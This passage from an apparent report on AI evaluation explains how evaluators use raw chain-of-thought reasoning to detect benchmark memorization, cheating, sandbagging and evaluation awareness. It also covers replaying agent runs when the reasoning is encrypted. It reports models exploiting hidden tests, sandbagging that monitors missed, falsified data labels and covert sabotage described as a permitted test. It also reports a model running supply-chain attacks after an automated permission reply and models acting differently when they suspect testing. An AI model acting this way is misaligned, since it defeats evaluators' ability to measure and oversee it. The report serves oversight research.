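A raw chain of thought can contain signs of recall, such as the name of the source, an answer that appears before its derivation, or details that aren't in the prompt.

In Claude Opus 4.5's system card, Anthropic published an answer that it took as a sign of memorization. The AIME problem asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, and then for the sum of the fraction's numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5 arrived at 27,903/32,768, which is slightly wrong, and then wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The real sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic searched its training data and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers that its filters had missed.

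The false sum was in the visible answer, so a customer could have noticed it too. The reasoning block contained only the factorization of 2025. If Anthropic had hidden that block, an outsider might have thought the model had derived 237 properly there and then written up the solution carelessly. Even the visible block doesn't prove that the model memorized the answer. The correct fraction, 27,904/32,768, reduces to 109/128, and the model was close enough to that fraction that it may have done the last steps without writing them down.

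A correct detail in a model's reasoning that wasn't in the prompt can suggest that the model is familiar with that type of problem. ARC Prize's earlier puzzles consist of grids of numbers, which its website displays as colors. ARC Prize (2025) found that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colors. ARC Prize doesn't say whether this text was the raw reasoning or a summary. If it came through Google's ordinary API, it was a summary, and a summarizer that knew the puzzles could have added the colors.

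The absence of such signs doesn't show that an answer wasn't memorized. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) reports that written reasoning can mask memorization. The model may also have memorized the derivation itself. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested existing detection methods on deliberately contaminated models, and found that they detected little evidence of contamination when an advanced reasoning model had been trained on test items with worked reasoning.

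Signs that a model recalled an answer don't prove that it relied on that recall. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a coding problem in which the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution and reproduced its exact helper functions.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard coding benchmark until early 2026. Its 500 problems come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, or code change, that passes tests it isn't given. The original fix, known as the gold patch, is public.

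In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had flawed tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected other correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 struggled with, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it.

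The flawed tests helped reveal the contamination. If a problem's tests are almost impossible to pass from its description, a model that passes them may have information from elsewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes.

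An outsider with enough engineers could have repeated much of this by reviewing the tests and checking which models pass the nearly impossible problems. The name "edit_only" would also have been visible in GPT-5.2's patch. But an outsider could have read the remark about Django versions only in the raw reasoning, or in a summary that happened to keep it. The remark makes a lucky guess at the name unlikely. It also suggests that the model knew Django's history, as an experienced Django programmer would, so it may not have been reciting the gold patch.

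OpenAI had no comparable evidence about its rivals, because it was an outside evaluator of their models. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which it says it chose in order to exclude reasoning models. GPT-5 received each problem's number, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized, and could vary its instructions or write the beginning of the other model's reply. One judge model rated how much new information appeared, and another checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't leaked too much. People reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

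All three models reproduced specifics of some problems, and OpenAI concluded that every frontier model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. Its published examples vary in how strongly they support this. Gemini received only a problem number and returned a gold patch with the correct new code and line numbers, which is hard to explain without memorization. Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and a comment word for word, but the fix deleted those lines from the public project, so the model could have learned them from the project without training on the fix. GPT-5.2-Chat was given a hint that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which reveals much of the solution, though it also reproduced the exact condition in the fix.

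Outsiders could repeat this questioning wherever the API allows the same prompts, since it uses only the models' replies. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so readers can't tell from the audit how much memorization raised each model's score.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and retracted the recommendation.

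### Rewriting the problems

An evaluator can test for memorization by changing a problem so that its answer changes. If the earlier example asked about multiples of 3 or 5 up to 200 instead of 100, the correct answer would be 93. If a model still answered 47, the evaluator could tell without any reasoning text that it had memorized the answer. Usually, though, the evaluator sees only a lower score on the changed problems.

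In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised SWE-bench Verified's projects without changing what the code does. They reworded the task, renamed files and functions ("QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across the four models they tested, which included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

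The usual objection is that rewriting a problem may make it harder. Chen and colleagues tested this by disguising problems from after the models' release. Pass rates on these held steady, although the agents took more steps, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the fall on the older problems. But the agents could still have done better on the original versions of those problems because they knew the projects, rather than because they remembered particular fixes. More than 80% of their extra actions went into exploring the code, as one would expect if the disguise had made familiar projects unfamiliar.

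The method can also show that contamination had little effect on scores. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in scientific papers, in its training data. It then altered 100 items by hand, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Unless the altered items were easier, memorization can't have helped much. Anthropic couldn't make comparable variants of most questions in MMMU-Pro, another picture-based test, so it left those results out.

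Rewriting questions can miss a model that has memorized a method, since the method may still work with new numbers. *The Illusion of Reasoning* proposes a test that also turns off the model's reasoning. If the model still answers the benchmark's questions correctly but does far worse on reference questions, it is probably recalling the answers. The study covered both closed and open models. The test will be harder to apply when customers can't turn off a model's reasoning.

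### New problems and private ones

A model can't have memorized a problem that didn't exist when its training data ended. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad opened on March 21, after the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.8. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's results, reports that the model scored 96.7%, up from 69.3% for its predecessor, and treats contamination as ruled out.

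A model can't have memorized the olympiad's six problems if they were published after its training cutoff, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for that date. The model's release date is a safer dividing line. New problems can still resemble old ones, and the next model may have been trained on them. A lower score on this year's problems than on last year's doesn't prove that the model memorized last year's, because this year's may be harder.

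Keeping the questions secret protects them for longer. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports top scores only on test sets it has not made public, to reduce the risk of contamination. But testing a closed model means sending the questions to the provider's servers, so the evaluator has to trust the provider not to train on them. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding flawed questions like those OpenAI's reviewers found in SWE-bench Verified.

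A private test set doesn't rule out recall of similar problems either. ARC Prize believes that models are overfitting to its first two benchmarks, meaning they have learned the public tasks so well that they do better on similar private ones. It cites Gemini's color names as evidence. It can't tell whether developers did this on purpose or how much the overfitting raises scores.

### Asking the model to recite

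A simple test for memorization is to give a model part of a benchmark item and ask for the rest, as OpenAI did when it questioned rival models. Chen and colleagues did this more systematically, revealing SWE-bench Verified problems piece by piece while experts checked each reply for details that the prompt hadn't yet supplied. For every model they tested, more than 65% of problems showed clear signs of leakage, and the model recalled the patch or the tests for more than 18% of problems.

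A model can also infer a correct reply. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified problems and up to 53% for problems from outside the benchmark. A model that knows how programmers organize their projects can evidently guess many file names, so reciting a long passage verbatim is much better evidence of memorization. Failure to recite is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized the solution, because it may refuse, or may recall the solution only when it sees the code. Even a model that can recite a solution may have worked it out during the test.

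Evaluators can also compare a model's patches with the gold patches. Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor to rate how likely each patch was to be memorized, and told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. One setting removed 8% to 15% of the problems on each of three benchmarks, which narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. *SWE Atlas* (2026) made a similar comparison on its own tasks and found no verbatim copying, but notes that this doesn't rule out memorization. A model could remember the idea of a fix and write it in its own words.

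*BenchChecker* (2026) found that excluding contaminated problems lowered the pass rates of the ten best SWE-bench Verified entries by up to 11.8%. The relative drops were above 20% on problems rated at one to four hours of work and below 10% on shorter ones. The study concludes that models rely more on memory for harder problems. But if the excluded problems were mainly ones that a model had solved, part of the difference arises because pass rates are lower on harder problems. Removing a fifth of the solved problems lowers a 90% pass rate only to 88%, but a 40% pass rate to 35%.

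*Cross-Context Verification* proposes asking a model to solve the same problem in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorized answer will stay the same while a reasoned one will vary. This works poorly when a bug has one obvious fix. The study also notes that most API-only models can't be tested using the probabilities they assign to each token, which can show whether a text is unusually predictable to a model.

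### An 18-point gap

Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 original items and 62% on rewritten versions of them. The table lists possible explanations.

| Explanation | What a raw chain of thought might show | A check without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalled answers to the originals | An answer before any working, or a named source | Ask it to recite the items; look for old answers to new questions |
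| It relied on similar problems or familiar names | A known method applied where it no longer fits | Change the names and the numbers separately |
| It found the original answers online | A plan to search for the benchmark | Read the harness's search log |
| Rewriting made the problems harder | The same method, with a slip in a longer calculation | Rewrite problems newer than the model |
| Rewriting introduced mistakes | Doubt about the wording, or a sound solution that contradicts the answer key | Have experts solve the new versions |
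| Chance | Nothing useful | Test more items |

The 18 points are not the share of items the model memorized. Suppose recall is the only cause, the model gets every memorized item right, and it would otherwise solve 62% of them. If m is the memorized share, then

0.80 = m + (1 − m) × 0.62

so m = 0.18 / 0.38, or 47%. The model would have memorized almost half of the test, but it could have solved most of those items anyway. Chance also makes the gap uncertain. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, a standard 95% interval runs from about 6 to 30 points.

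A trace would help most in separating recall from harder calculations, misread wording and wrong answer keys. The evaluator could start with the pairs where the model got the original right and the rewritten version wrong. There must be between 18 and 38 such pairs. If the model worked through both versions in the same way and made a mistake with a larger number, the rewriting probably made the problem harder. If it wrote the original answer at once and then struggled with the new version, recall is more likely. But a full derivation of the original wouldn't rule out recall, because the model could have memorized the derivation too.

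## Can an evaluator tell whether a model cheated, held back or knew it was being tested?

Memorization can inflate a score even if the model does nothing wrong during the test. A model can also inflate its score by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It can lower its score by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. And it may behave better than usual if it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested.

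An evaluator can't always tell from a complete log of a model's actions whether it cheated, held back or knew it was being tested. A coding agent that opened a file containing the expected answers may have gone looking for them, or it may have opened every file in the folder. If a model gives a wrong answer about dangerous chemistry, the log looks the same whether it didn't know the answer or chose to hide it. If an agent asks permission before deleting a database, it may always ask, or it may have guessed that a grader was watching. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the log whether the model would do the same for a real customer.

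### What METR found in GPT-5's reasoning

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 is the fullest example of what an outside evaluator can learn from raw reasoning. During the three-week evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning in some of the tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that AI review of the reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

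METR also inspected some of the reasoning by hand. GPT-5 sometimes considered whether it was in a test, and sometimes changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly recognized a METR task, calling it the "well-known Metr 'Fix Embedding' challenge", so it may have read about the task in training. In other runs it named the wrong test or organization, so a confident remark doesn't prove that the model has correctly identified the test it is in.

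The finding on sandbagging depends on how reliably the monitor detects it. If a monitor catches every sandbagged run and finds none in 789, the true share of sandbagged runs is below 0.4% with 95% confidence. If it catches only one such run in ten, the share could be almost 4%. And if GPT-5 had learned to keep signs of sandbagging out of the text, the monitor could have missed every case.

METR therefore also relied on other evidence. It estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes, meaning that the model completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. This fit the trend in earlier models, but a sandbagging model might aim for a score that fits the trend, so the trend alone can't rule out sandbagging. METR also judged that GPT-5's failures on at least seven tasks it never solved came from real limits in its abilities.

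OpenAI provided the remaining evidence. It told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that no direct training pressure had pushed GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. METR used a similar assurance when it later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An outside evaluator can't check such statements by reading transcripts. The developer can also be honestly mistaken, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally given graders access to the chain of thought.

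METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its capabilities. It expected that a sufficiently capable model could deliberately underperform on its tests, but thought that doing so robustly without being noticed was probably well beyond current models.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, again with access to raw reasoning, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

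The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about Sol's limits.

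METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI shared, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

The best estimate of Sol's ability depends on whether it could have solved those tasks without cheating, and raw reasoning could help evaluators judge that. If a model writes that it has tried everything and will now look for the hidden tests, counting the attempt as a failure seems right. But if it has already worked out a sound solution and cheats to save time, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability.

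Undetected cheating also inflates the standard figure, because the evaluator counts it as honest success. In the example with ten tasks, an evaluator that noticed only two of the four cheats would report 50% instead of 30%. An evaluator that misses cheating because it can't read the reasoning will therefore tend to overestimate what the model can do legitimately.

### What the reasoning adds to the actions

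In its summary of the Sol evaluation, METR doesn't explain how it detected the cheating or how much it would have missed without the reasoning. Both of its examples would probably have left evidence in the model's actions. Anyone who reads the submitted code can find an exploit in it, and a harness can log access to hidden files.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra also show that a monitor can catch some misbehavior from actions alone. In the decoy-server test, some successful attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning, but a monitor with the whole record caught every one. OpenAI expects actions alone to be enough to detect many severe kinds of misbehavior, such as highly destructive acts. Shiromani and Richter's monitor also didn't need the hidden reasoning once it had a suitable threshold.

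The reasoning can show whether the model knew it was doing something wrong. METR reports that AI systems that cheated in its tests knew that users didn't want this and did it anyway. This affects what the evaluator should expect next, because clearer instructions may stop a model that misunderstood the rules but may not stop one that understood and ignored them.

In one case from the UK AI Security Institute's test of Astra, the model's reasoning changes the interpretation of its behavior. The institute gave Astra difficult security tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

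Astra often asked for permission first, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes then went ahead. In some of these runs, Astra noted in its raw reasoning that the reply was probably automated, so it went ahead without believing that anyone had read its request. An evaluator who saw only the log could reasonably conclude that Astra had mistaken the reply for a person's approval.

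But more text doesn't always help a monitor. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) describes a test in which the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behavior in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the records with violations when it read the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the difference.

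One possible reason is that the reasoning contained an innocent explanation that misled the monitor. This happened in one of OpenAI's tests, where Astra had instructions to sabotage a system covertly. Astra sent requests to an unmonitored model and described the change as a permitted test. A monitor that could see both the actions and the reasoning didn't flag it. The institute also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

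An evaluator can reduce this risk by running the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once on the actions and reasoning together, and investigating any record that either run flags. At the rates Exame reports, the two runs together would miss at most 19% of the violations, though they would probably raise more false alarms. An evaluator who has only the actions can't do the second run, but in this test would have missed fewer violations than one who used only the second run.

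### How often do models suspect a test?

Evaluation awareness is harder to find in a model's actions, because a model can recognize a test without acting on it. Evaluators usually search the reasoning for remarks about being tested.

Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deception by AI models, has used this method on several recent models. When it tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, it saw so many signs that the model knew it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

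Similarly, Apollo couldn't say whether GPT-6 Astra was more aware of being tested than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought. In results that OpenAI published, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at "xhigh" effort and 50.6% at "max", compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh".

That gap affects how to interpret a simulated research task in which Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra may be much more honest than Sol, or it may have been better at recognizing the test. Apollo had only three days for its evaluation and says that Astra's low rates of misbehavior are not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

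A model that mentions in its reasoning that it may be being tested doesn't necessarily act differently because of that suspicion. Apollo found less evaluation awareness in transcripts where GPT-5 acted covertly than in its other transcripts. This correlation fits the idea that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but doesn't establish it, because the same features of a scenario might make a model both less suspicious and more willing to deceive.

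An experiment on OpenAI's o3 gives stronger evidence that suspecting a test changes the model's behavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes how researchers edited o3's reasoning and let it continue from the edited text. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers can't repeat the experiment because they don't have the raw reasoning to edit.

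Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra often considered whether the environment was real, and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked outside software only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could be harmed, the test would overstate the danger. The institute calls this the main limitation of its results. But it notes that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake may still attack real ones.

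### Comparing tests with real use

In November 2026, according to Exame, OpenAI compared how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation during a test and during ordinary work. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analyzed from real use of Codex, its coding agent. The difference matters because models that voice this suspicion more often in a test may behave differently there than they do elsewhere.

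The ranges don't overlap, so every model voiced suspicion more often in the test than in real work. Exame doesn't report which two figures belong to the same model, so the ratio for any one model could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 18. The models also sometimes voiced suspicion during real work, which is another reason not to assume that a model that does so knows it is being tested.

These results come from one test, and models might show less evaluation awareness in a more realistic one. For Astra's release, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol generate a new ending in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models, was 0.76%.

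OpenAI then used the reasoning to check whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behavior. Across all tasks, Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. On the tasks where neither model voiced suspicion of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer. This is evidence that the improvement was not just a response to suspected testing, though OpenAI could exclude only the tasks where a model wrote its suspicion down. An outside evaluator would need realistic private tasks and the raw reasoning to run the same check.

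OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioral alignment tests. The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware of a test unless OpenAI changes course. One comparison between two models can't establish that, but an evaluator can't rule it out.

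### Sandbagging

To detect sandbagging, an evaluator has to look for a skill the model didn't show. The model's actions are poor evidence of this because, as OpenAI's card for Astra explains, a deliberate failure can look the same as a real one. The model's reasoning might show which it was.

OpenAI tested how well this works by telling models to underperform. On one test, WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, these instructions lowered both Astra's and Sol's scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. An outside evaluator who saw only the lower score would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

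OpenAI then had a monitor read the reasoning on questions that the model normally answered correctly but now got wrong. When OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, the monitor still caught almost all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

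This test measured what Astra can do, so it doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything, Astra didn't conceal the sandbagging. The danger would come from a model with its own reason to look weak. Still, OpenAI's monitor missed most of the deliberately wrong answers, even though OpenAI had the raw text and knew which answers those were. Outside evaluators would be unlikely to catch more from a summary of the same reasoning.

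The monitor's instructions matter too. OpenAI tried the first stage of its general monitoring system, which is given the whole record but isn't designed specifically to find sandbagging. On WMDP, it caught almost none of either model's sandbagging, although a monitor looking for signs of sandbagging had found nearly all of Sol's in its reasoning. An evaluator who obtains raw reasoning therefore still has to decide what to search for.

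Sandbagging on a multiple-choice test may be especially easy to hide because choosing a wrong letter takes little thought. METR found that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that it had used the clue. A model trying to keep its score just below a safety threshold across a hundred difficult tasks might need more planning, so it might reveal more.

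An evaluator can also try to bring out a hidden skill by training the model. METR suggested in its GPT-5 work that stronger fine-tuning or additional training may become necessary. If a model improves sharply after training on only a few examples, it probably had most of the skill already. The evaluator doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning for this test, but does need permission to train the model.

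### Apollo's case for access to the model's internals

A model whose reasoning never mentions a test may still have suspected one. Apollo's main evidence for this comes from Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't write down, using probes (simple classifiers trained on activations from contrasting sets of prompts) and a tool that translates activations into words. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model expressed awareness at a rate of 0.8%. If the two groups don't overlap, an evaluator who read all the raw reasoning would have found only about one in nine cases of awareness. With another translation tool, Anthropic found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time.

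A probe may respond to formatting that tests have in common rather than to the model's belief that it is being tested, and a translation tool may produce a plausible description of something that isn't there. Changing the model's activations gives more convincing evidence. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns related to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behavior then increased. The o3 experiment was similar, but the researchers changed the text instead.

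Apollo argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, including at a minimum raw chains of thought, activations, versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, and permission to fine-tune it. If a developer can make a model less aware that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It also proposes giving them access equivalent to that of the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. The work could take place in isolated environments to protect trade secrets.

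METR's experience with Sol supports part of this argument. METR was reassured that Sol cheated fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But careful concealment is harder to notice than open cheating, and some of the incidents OpenAI reported to METR involved attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says that ruling this out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

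Apollo's case is strongest for detecting and testing evaluation awareness, where changing a model's reasoning or activations has changed its behavior. Its evidence on sandbagging is thinner. Apollo says signs in activations are harder to train away than signs in text, which is plausible, but Apollo cites no experiment that compares the two. The activation results it cites all come from Anthropic's work on its own models, and outside evaluators can't check them without the access Apollo is asking for.

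## Can an agent evaluation be replayed when its reasoning is encrypted?

The researchers who edited o3's reasoning could have the model continue from the edited version because they had the text of its reasoning. Most evaluators would like to do something similar with their own records, because a single agent run doesn't show what would have happened if a file had been missing or a warning had been clearer.

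An evaluator can read a stored run or score it again under different rules, as METR did when it counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways. Both uses require only the record. The evaluator can also continue the run from a chosen step, or change one element, such as a tool result, to see what the agent does next. These uses also require the model, which must have everything it had at that step, including its earlier reasoning.

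### How the reasoning gets from one step to the next

A model has no memory between requests. At step 26 of a run, it works from the instructions, the previous 25 tool calls and their results. If the request doesn't include its earlier reasoning, the model has to infer from its past actions why it took them.

OpenAI offers two ways to include a model's earlier reasoning in a new request. OpenAI can store the exchange, and then the harness only has to send the ID of the previous response. Or the harness can keep the reasoning itself, as an encrypted item that OpenAI provides for customers whose data it doesn't store. A sample item in a developer forum thread, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, has an ID, a long unreadable string and a readable summary. In its Java library reference, *Class ResponseReasoningItem*, OpenAI tells developers who manage the conversation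 themselves to send these items back on later turns.

An evaluator may have to choose between stored responses and encrypted reasoning before the run starts. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a customer whose jobs required storage asked for the encrypted reasoning afterwards and got the error "Encrypted content cannot be requested for persisted responses." The customer complained that this prevented them from moving a conversation to another project or resuming it after 30 days. In *store: false breaks multi-turn computer-use*, another customer had turned storage off and got one error when they sent the reasoning item back and a different one when they left it out. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have fixed both problems, but an evaluator should test a two-step run before paying for a long one.

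OpenAI also offers compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a condensed version. This version also comes back as an item with encrypted content. The evaluator still has its own copy of the older steps but can't see what the condensed version kept. Suppose an agent reads a file at step 3 that prohibits deleting backups, OpenAI compacts the conversation at step 20, and the agent deletes a backup at step 26. The agent may have ignored the rule, or the condensed version may have omitted it.

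Anthropic attaches a signature to each reasoning block and checks it when the harness sends the block back, to confirm that Claude generated it. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic also ties each block to the conversation before it and requires the harness to return all earlier assistant content unchanged. On current models the signature contains the full reasoning, encrypted, so even if the API accepted an edited summary, the model would presumably continue from the original reasoning.

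Anthropic treats a whole series of tool calls as a single turn, even if it takes 40 requests. Under its 2025 rules, a customer couldn't switch reasoning on or off partway through a turn. If reasoning was on and the customer sent back the last tool call without its reasoning block, Anthropic rejected the request. Newer models can skip reasoning on a step, so the API presumably can't require a block every time.

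If a safety filter has encrypted, or redacted, a block of Claude's reasoning, Anthropic decrypts the block when a customer sends it back, so Claude can continue without losing context. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also sells access to Claude and applies the same rules. AWS's *Thinking encryption* gives customers a test phrase that makes Claude return a redacted block. Evaluators can use the phrase to check that their harness handles such blocks properly.

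Google calls its encrypted reasoning a thought signature. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, its API returned an error if a developer sent back a tool call without the signature. For ordinary chat, Google only warned that leaving the signature out could make answers worse. It also provided a placeholder signature for tool calls that Gemini 3 hadn't generated, such as those from an older model's run. An evaluator could use the placeholder to insert an action the model never took, but couldn't insert reasoning to go with it.

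| Block | What the customer can read | Editing it or leaving it out | Using it elsewhere | If it's missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reasoning item | A summary, on request | The customer can't edit it; OpenAI says to include it | One customer wanted it for moving between projects | The model loses its earlier reasoning, or the request fails |
| OpenAI compaction item | Nothing | The customer can't edit it, but can send the original steps instead if they fit | Needs testing | The model loses the older steps |
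| Anthropic thinking block | A summary, on most models only on request | It must go back unchanged during tool use | Reportedly fails with another model | An error under the 2025 rules |
| Anthropic redacted block | Nothing | It must go back unchanged during tool use | Needs testing | The model loses that part of its reasoning, or the request fails |
| Google thought signature | Nothing in the signature; a summary separately | It must go back unchanged with tool calls | Gemini 3 took a placeholder for other models' calls | An error for Gemini 3 tool calls |

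There is little evidence on whether reasoning blocks from one model work with another. According to an anonymous description of Anthropic's coding agent, *Thinking signature preservation across turns (and stripping on model switch)*, Claude Code removes old reasoning blocks when the user changes models, because the request would otherwise fail with a signature error. An evaluator shouldn't assume that the blocks will work if it gives its archive to another organization or continues a run with a newer version of the model.

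### A 40-step run with a change at step 25

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server. In its reasoning at step 12, it plans to delete every folder over 50 gigabytes that nobody seems to need. At step 25, it checks when anyone last opened one large folder, and the tool returns "400 days ago". The agent deletes that folder at step 26, moves on to other folders, and reports at step 40 that it has finished.

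The evaluator wants to know whether the date led the agent to delete the folder. It restores the server's files to their state at step 25, changes the tool result to "today", and has the model generate step 26 again.

One attempt would show little, because a model can act differently each time even if nothing has changed. The evaluator therefore needs many attempts with the altered result and as many with the original one. With 100 of each, generating only step 26 takes 200 requests. Running every attempt through step 40 would take 3,000.

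The table gives invented results for the number of attempts, out of 100, in which the agent deletes the folder.

| What the model gets back | Tool result "400 days ago" | Tool result "today" |
|---|---|---|
| All its earlier reasoning, raw or encrypted | 90 | 30 |
| None of its earlier reasoning | 50 | 20 |

With the earlier reasoning in place, changing the date lowers the deletion rate by 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 49 to 71. Without the reasoning, changing the date shifts the rate by only 30 points. The 30-point result is fair for an agent that no longer has its plan, but the agent in the recorded run still had it. Comparing the 90% rate with the 20% rate would wrongly attribute a 70-point effect to the date, because those two results differ in both the date and whether the reasoning was present.

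Encrypted blocks work as well as raw text in this experiment because the evaluator's change came after every block it sent back. The evaluator doesn't need the blocks from steps 26 to 40, since the model generates new ones.

Changing an earlier step is harder. If the evaluator alters the result of step 10 but keeps steps 11 to 25 as recorded, the later reasoning responds to a result that is no longer in the conversation. Anthropic's API might then reject the encrypted reasoning blocks. If it accepted them, the model's reasoning would conflict with the visible record, and the evaluator couldn't see where. With the raw text, the evaluator could find and correct the affected passages. Without it, the evaluator has to regenerate everything after step 10, and the new run may never reach the decision about the folder.

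| Use of the stored run | Raw text | Encrypted block | No block |
|---|---|---|---|
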